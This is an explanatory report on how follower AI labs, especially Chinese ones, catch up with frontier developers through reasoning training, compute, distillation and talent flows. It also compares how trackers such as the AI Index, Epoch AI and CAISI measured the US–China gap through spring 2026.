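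It is hard to tell how much researchers changing jobs helped followers catch up, because nobody can count the ideas they take with them. Researchers leave the leaders for smaller rivals, for example OpenAI for Mistral, but they also move the other way. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's yearly pay at around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders may well gain more people than they lose, but a researcher who leaves a leader can tell a follower more than one moving the other way can tell the leader, whose staff already know most of what the follower's staff know. Researchers can also pass on ideas without changing jobs. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers go home and discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends.

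Followers also learn from each other. Lambert describes Chinese developers as deliberately building on their peers' published work, and thinks this spreads good ideas faster than gossip does among American developers. Open-weight models help because anyone can experiment on them. Researchers in both countries once used Meta's Llama models for this, and later moved to Alibaba's Qwen. Followers can learn in these ways even if the leader publishes nothing, though the leader can also read what they publish. By July 2026, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

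Knowing that a result is possible helps followers almost exclusively. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. A leader has to spend time and computing power on ideas that may fail. Once it shows that one works, its rivals can pursue it with much less risk, even if they know few of the details. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months.

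*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole history of language models as cycles of this kind. A leading company discovers something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next jump. If this is right, a small gap late in a cycle is weak evidence of how far ahead the next discovery will put the leader.

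Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Copying has not replaced research either. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

### DeepSeek's R1

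The best-known case began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It scored 135.3 on the ECI, six points above the version of GPT-4o from a month earlier. The full o1 followed in December and scored 142.3. OpenAI had shown that training models to reason could produce a large jump in scores, but it said little about how to do it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was already publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before answering, so the idea was not entirely new to OpenAI's rivals.

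On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its parameters and a detailed account of its training. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company first built an experimental model called R1-Zero. It took an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek then compared the attempts with each other, using a method that it had published before o1 came out:

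advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct. Each gets a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, or judge its reasoning, as long as someone can check the answer.

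DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer out of 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try different approaches.

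R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning (training by reward). Next it had the model generate many answers and trained it on the good ones, along with ordinary writing and question-answering. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. These later stages mostly made the model better at following instructions and more pleasant to use. They hardly changed the mathematics score, which ended at 79.8%.

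V3, the model R1 was built on, was itself cheap to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure covers the final training run but not staff or earlier experiments, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to catch up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, with comparable or worse results.

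*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the figure DeepSeek reported, which some people had doubted. V3 has 671 billion parameters but saves a great deal of computation by using only 37 billion of them for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. DeepSeek was using known principles well. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 trillion trillion operations in all, against perhaps 40 trillion trillion for o1, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

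R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, four points above o1-preview, which had come out a little over four months earlier, and three points below the full o1. An updated R1 in May 2025 reached 141.8, half a point below o1 and well within the margin of error. Cloutier and colleagues, using benchmarks they chose for the period, place the original R1 further behind and find that the gap closed with the May update, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By either measure, a developer with perhaps a tenth of the training computation had reproduced the leader's most important advance of 2024 in well under a year.

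DeepSeek had not reproduced everything. It acknowledged that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. R1 was also not much better than V3 at software engineering, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on code, which takes a long time to test. Cloutier and colleagues even say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. And OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, on December 20, 2024. When o3 went on sale in April, it scored 146.8, more than seven points above the original R1. So R1 came close to the best model people could use in January 2025, but probably not to the best model OpenAI had.

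Whether DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's models is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI, which hides o1's reasoning from users by default, accused DeepSeek of extracting it anyway. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, but wrote that it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training, a denial that doesn't cover later stages of training. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek had used American models to train both V3 and R1.

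If DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero is accurate, the model improved by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so copied reasoning was not essential to the main result. DeepSeek may have needed o1 mainly as evidence that such training was worth scaling up. Text from stronger models may still have given V3-Base a better starting point, a possibility DeepSeek itself raises.

### xAI buys its way to the frontier

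The American company xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, caught up in nearly the opposite way. The table compares xAI's models with others, using Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and its ECI scores as of December 2025. The figures for o1 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
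| Grok 2 | xAI | August 2024 | 30 | 130.4 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 40 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 380 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |

Within six months, xAI went from a model trained with about one and a half times GPT-4's computation to Grok 3, trained with nearly 17 times GPT-4's. Grok 3 came out ten days before GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series, and had about the same training computation and score. Once it had the chips, a company less than two years old could roughly match the result of a very large OpenAI training run. By July 2025, Grok 4 was level with o3.

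This bears on the idea that leads compound through capital, because here the money went to a newcomer with no lead. It shows that investors will sometimes pay for a follower to catch up, though one well-funded entrant doesn't mean capital is equally available to everyone.

Catching up through chips alone was also expensive. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training computation as R1 and scored slightly lower. Reasoning explains part of the difference, since xAI's smaller Grok 3 mini scored 140.7 when Epoch AI tested it at high reasoning effort, two points more than the full-size model. Epoch thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. American export controls would have prevented Chinese companies from following xAI's example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites an interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us"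 and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

### Distillation

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can still pay to use other developers' models. In distillation, it uses a stronger model, called the teacher, to train its own, called the student. The term originally meant only training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see those probabilities, so they train the student on the teacher's answers instead.

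The practice was already under way when R1 appeared. In November 2024, two months after o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Their paper is one of more than 300 documents in a Reuters review, published in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

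DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller Qwen models, which provided some of the clearest evidence of what distillation can do. Epoch AI compiled the results below, where MATH is a set of competition problems and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
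| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. A follower that distils may therefore look closer to the leader on some benchmarks than it is overall. Epoch AI estimates from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broad set of capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

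The most detailed public figures on distillation between rival companies date from February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese developers, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Most of the traffic targeted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

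Anthropic concluded that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It can see the traffic better than anyone else, but it cannot see what the three companies did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Its figures are weak evidence about early 2025 because they mostly concern skills that R1 lacked.

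Lambert, writing in Interconnects, guessed that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. He called DeepSeek's share negligible, which may be slightly too strong. If its exchanges were as long as he assumed for the other two, they came to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. He may still be right about the effect, because teaching an existing skill to a small model is much easier than improving a frontier model.

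Lambert's main doubt is about how much a follower can gain from a stronger model's answers. Training on text from a strong teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out what works is a research problem in itself. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model cannot supply. He therefore doesn't consider distillation crucial, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise says that text from frontier models is a very good starting point for training a model to reason, but not the main driver of Chinese progress.

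Three US security agencies called distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation's share in the catch-up is unknown because nobody has published a comparison of two similar models, one trained with a rival's answers and one without.

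A student model can surpass the teacher it was distilled from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook the larger Claude 3 Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He concludes that a Chinese model could pass the leading American models in the same way, though he considers it unlikely. Anthropic combined distillation with its own newer methods, and a follower would need better methods as well as distillation.

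### What a leader could withhold

Followers can catch up in several ways without the leader's cooperation. Chips would get cheaper and followers would invent and share methods even if OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 and little about o1, yet rivals matched GPT-4 in about a year and came close to o1 within months. A leader also has limited power to stop its staff from leaving or talking.

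Distillation is different because it requires access to the leader's answers. Epoch AI points out that the leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers. This would also stop followers from using those models in their own research and, if the leader didn't announce its results, delay rivals in learning what is possible. R1's history suggests that this delay could matter a good deal, since DeepSeek already had a suitable base model and its own training method when OpenAI showed how far reasoning could go.

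Opinions differ on how much a follower would lose. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies like ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. In August 2026 Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that developers increasingly use strong open-weight models as teachers, so a follower can partly replace the leader's answers with another follower's. But that teacher would also be behind the frontier. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China would have on its own from those it derives from the United States. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to restrict.

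Leading developers have so far withheld little, because they make money by selling access to their models. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that no leading company would risk giving up those sales, though limits on access and chips did tighten later that year. If a model becomes valuable for AI research, its developer gains more by using it privately and loses more by letting rivals use it or learn from it. Feedback could therefore rise while the catch-up rate falls, and a lead could start to compound sooner than a change in either one alone would suggest. The catch-up rate in 2024 and early 2025 reflects a period when leaders had much less reason to hold their models back.

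## 2025 to spring 2026: what the trackers measured

By early 2025, several organizations were regularly estimating how far the followers trailed. A year later their estimates seemed to disagree badly, largely because they were in different units. Stanford HAI, which compiles the yearly AI Index, concluded from March 2026 ratings that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center for AI, found that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at seven months for Chinese models since 2023 but only four months for open-weight models in 2026, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

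### The AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) draws much of its evidence for convergence from Arena ratings. Within a year, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9% to 5.4%, and the gap between the top two fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025, when their ratings were 1,385 and 1,362. Stanford HAI thought this confirmed the 2023 prediction that AI companies had no technological moat.

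Four well-known benchmarks pointed the same way. The table gives the American lead over China in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 31.6 | 3.7 |

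According to Stanford HAI, fewer than 25 Arena points separated the top four American companies in March 2026, down from about 97 a year earlier. Anthropic had a rating of 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

However, the companies in that top four had changed. The next table shows how many points each company was behind the leader, based on the ratings in the two editions.

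| Company | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 23 | 79 |
| xAI | 97 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 101 | 0 |
| Meta | 116 | 168 |
| Mistral | 133 | 87 |

The top four moved closer together because xAI and Anthropic caught up and DeepSeek dropped out of the group. Across all seven companies, the gap between first and last grew from 133 points to 168. The comparison is rough. The 2026 edition uses ratings that correct for style, but the 2025 edition probably doesn't, because Arena made that correction standard only in May 2025.

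The same change affected the US–China figure. In the 2026 edition, the American lead in February 2025 is five points instead of the earlier 23, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400. Neither model had changed. By March 2026 the lead had grown to 39 points, or 2.7%, so the gap that Stanford HAI described as effectively closed was wider than it had been a year earlier, whether the starting figure is five or 23.

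Stanford HAI concluded, by contrast, that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened". In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna, by 174 points. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B helped cut the closed models' lead to seven points by August 2024, but in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, by 49. That was only ten points different from the US–China gap, which Stanford HAI described as closed. The descriptions differ mainly because the US–China gap had been very large in 2023, while the open–closed gap had been almost nothing in August 2024.

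### Why a percentage of a rating misleads

Stanford HAI calculates its percentages by dividing the difference between two ratings by one of the ratings. But the Arena scale, unlike price or distance, has an arbitrary zero, so the percentages depend on where Arena sets it. With the same votes, adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the American lead of 39 points from 2.7% to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%.

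The 2026 edition gives the open–closed gap as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in the main text. The figures differ because the summary divides the 49-point gap by 1,503, while the main text divides it by 1,454.

The table uses the Arena formula to convert score differences into expected shares of votes. These shares have a clear meaning and don't depend on where the score scale's zero is.

| Comparison | Date | Points | Published percentage | Leader's expected win rate |
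|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73.1% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% |
| US over China | February 2025, as first published | 23 | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| US over China | February 2025, as restated | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US over China | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |

The 9.26% lead in January 2024 was probably between 100 and 120 points, enough for the American model to win about two in three votes. The drop from there to nearly even odds in early 2025 was therefore real, at least in voters' preferences.

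Whether 55.6% is a small lead depends on how fast the ratings are rising. In the restated figures, the best American rating rose from 1,405 to 1,503 in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points equals about five months of progress. The conversion is rough, but it makes the AI Index much easier to reconcile with the other trackers, since a Chinese model about five months behind would still win 44% of the votes.

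The platform's votes measure which answer visitors prefer. Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the choice depends on tone or taste. A model that fails at long programming jobs loses few votes if few visitors give it such jobs. Stanford HAI also warns that developers may be able to test several variants of a model on the platform before choosing one to publish, which favors whichever variant was lucky or suits the voters. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

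Small differences are also within the margin of error. The top 15 models in early 2026 spanned about 46 points, and many of their error ranges overlapped. The restated gap between o1 and R1 was five points, which means Arena's voters could barely tell which was better. Stanford HAI states that American and Chinese models "traded places at the top" several times after early 2025, whereas Epoch finds that every frontier model was American.

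### Saturated tests

The benchmark results have a different problem, which is that scores bunch together near a test's ceiling. Stanford HAI itself lists MMLU and HumanEval among these saturated tests. Models still had some room to improve on MMMU at the end of 2024, when the best one scored 78.2% and human experts scored 82.6%. The American lead on that test had only shrunk from 13.5 points to 8.1.

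MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had become almost useless for ranking the best models by early 2026. The top 15 all scored between 87% and 91.2%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was third with 89.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 87.4%, although GPT-5.2 is about ten points higher on the ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 87.8%, but that is weak evidence that China had drawn level with OpenAI, because by the same test OpenAI had made no progress in a year.

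Saturation doesn't account for all of the narrowing. At the end of 2023, Chinese models were 17 to 32 points behind on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, and they must have improved a great deal to come within four points on each. But a saturated test doesn't measure how much further the leader has advanced in the meantime.

### Epoch AI's lags in months

Epoch AI designed its index to avoid that ceiling, and it reports lags directly. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model had scored no higher. The average lag was seven months, but that includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of whether the lag was growing or shrinking in 2025.

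The table shows how long individual American models kept their advantage. For each of five important OpenAI models, it lists the first Chinese model with a higher score from Epoch.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
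| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 |

The large improvement came with R1. The lag then rose again to between seven and nine months, with no sign of further convergence. Some of the margins are tiny (Kimi K2.5 beat o3 by one point), so individual entries could move by several months when Epoch re-estimates its scores. But Epoch noted in a separate analysis, with data up to December 2025, that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which was then eight months old.

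Epoch's figures for open-weight models look more favorable to the followers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It reported the average as three months. At times there was no measurable lag. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Another Epoch analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), found an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026.

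The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and one average covers almost three years while the other covers five months. They were also calculated differently, the earlier one over levels of capability and the later one over days.

Open-weight models trail by four months and Chinese models by seven, even though the two groups are mostly the same models. Part of the reason is that Meta, an American company, made the best open-weight models until well into 2024, so the open–closed lag was shorter than the Chinese lag in those years.

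The rest depends mostly on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these refits, so it could be a few points behind and still count as level. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

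The measured lag also depends on which release one counts from. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot was therefore eight months behind counting from the model it had passed, or five months behind counting from when the frontier moved above K2.6's score. Both figures are correct, and the range between them covers most of the range over which the trackers seem to disagree.

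### Public and private benchmarks

These lags all depend on benchmarks, and developers can see most benchmarks' questions. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate probably understates the true gap, partly because the leading companies hold some models back and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret.

One analysis tried to measure the second effect using 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. This produced about 110 measurements of the lag. By spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and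 eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The two sets share no tests, so the trend is less likely to be an accident of which tests people ran. Epoch's scores show the same pattern.

The size of the private lag is less certain, and several problems would exaggerate it. To keep their questions secret, private testers often have outside companies host the open-weight models, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the "private" questions were also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and testers have to send ARC-AGI questions to the servers of the closed companies whose models they test. If any of these companies learned from the questions, their closed models would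 have crossed the thresholds too early. The analysts also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which measurements were good enough to include, though they sometimes overruled it.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that followers train for public tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He writes that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and that the sellers later offer the same environments to followers at a steep discount. Chinese developers can usually keep up on a popular benchmark if someone can build an environment that resembles it.

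But Lambert thinks it would be "incredibly naive" to attribute Chinese models' scores to this alone. The models do surprisingly well on many obscure benchmarks, though very poorly on a few unusual ones, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. He expects them to struggle more as attention moves to law, accounting and health care, where training data is harder to get than public code.

SPAR (2026), a research program that compared developers' own figures with independent tests of the same models, found that developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The similarity is reassuring for comparisons between the two countries like those in the AI Index, which accepts companies' figures as accurate. It doesn't show whether Chinese developers train more for the tests than American developers do, because a model trained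 on a public benchmark would also do well when someone else ran that benchmark independently.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper compares V4 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and says V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports the same passage but adds that the gap feels larger.

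The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the American leaders. For DeepSeek V4, it used nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly.

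| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
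| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | not tested | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results using a simpler method related to Epoch's, which estimates a difficulty for each question but no slopes. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a question. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. V4's 460-point deficit means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given question are about 12 times V4's. CAISI judged that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On DeepSeek's published benchmarks, V4 had looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

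Brand and Lambert's main objection, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), is that three tests produce nearly all of the gap. The table supports this. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 16. On the other six tests, it averages four points behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. CAISI weights each field equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the first three tests carry half the total weight of the nine.

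That is not a serious flaw, because most of the other six tests are close to saturation and therefore less informative. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scores 99% and V4 96%. In odds, that is 99 to 1 against 24 to 1, a ratio of about four. The 34-point gap on PortBench is a ratio of about four and a half. The two gaps are therefore almost equally large in odds, although the SMT 2025 ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of wrong answers. PortBench and the other two separate the models more clearly because all of the models still have room to improve on them.

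Brand and Lambert note that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and estimated the rest, which makes the 32% figure less reliable. They also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, but it scored every model the same way, so this shouldn't affect the comparison much. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* mentions a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. This applies to PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret, but not to ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation.

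Another objection concerns the software around the models. CAISI gave each model the same basic agent, a simple program that lets the model run commands, and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would let each model use the program and instructions that suit it best. It isn't clear which side this would help. The two also disagree about the true gap, with Brand placing open-weight models closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

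Training for public tests may not fully explain V4's weak results, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, has almost the same profile. It scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the secret PortBench, against 74% and 44% for V4. OpenAI may train for benchmarks too, but a simpler explanation is that the secret tests are also harder, and that models somewhat below the frontier do well on easy tests and badly on hard ones. If so, saturation again explains part of the difference between public and secret scores.

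OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 mini a month before V4, as a budget alternative to its best models. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek was therefore competitive in the market for inexpensive models but well behind the best models.

### How much convergence remains

The leading American companies had converged by spring 2026, judging by their released models. In early 2023 OpenAI was 205 Arena points ahead of Google, which corresponds to winning 76% of votes. In March 2026 first and fourth place were 22 points apart, or about three months of progress at the previous year's pace. The best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on the ECI were also close in mid-April 2026, all scoring between 155 and 158.

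China's lag, measured from the release of the model it had most recently overtaken, fell from well over a year in 2024 to about four months in January 2025, then rose again to about eight. The latest figure is about five months if the lag is measured from the release of the first frontier model China has not matched, which is close to what the Arena ratings imply. A range of five to eight months for April 2026 fits the ECI, Arena and CAISI's evaluation, with CAISI's estimate of eight months at the upper end. The lag could be somewhat longer for unfamiliar kinds of work if the private benchmarks are right. Stanford HAI's description of the gap as "effectively closed" is hard to defend on this evidence.

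The gap in points may have doubled. R1 was three points behind the best available American model when it came out, and Kimi K2.6 was six points behind when it came out 15 months later. Over that period the best Chinese score rose by about 10 points a year and the best American score by about 12. The three-point increase in the gap is too small to be sure of, given the errors in each score. It is clear, though, that nearly all of the Chinese catch-up happened between mid-2024 and January 2025, and that Chinese developers roughly kept pace with the frontier for the next 15 months but got no closer to it.

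## August 2025: the claim that convergence refutes runaway leads

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It scored about three points above o3 on the ECI, a modest gain that disappointed people who had expected a much larger one. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomers" here means people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Sacks's main evidence against them was that the leading developers had converged.

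Others in Washington were drawing similar conclusions. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a Financial Times report. Analysts told the paper that the government no longer saw a risk in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and now wanted American chips and models to dominate the world. Mowshowitz objects that the administration had chosen this course well before GPT-5, but the argument from convergence gave it a justification.

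### Sacks's argument

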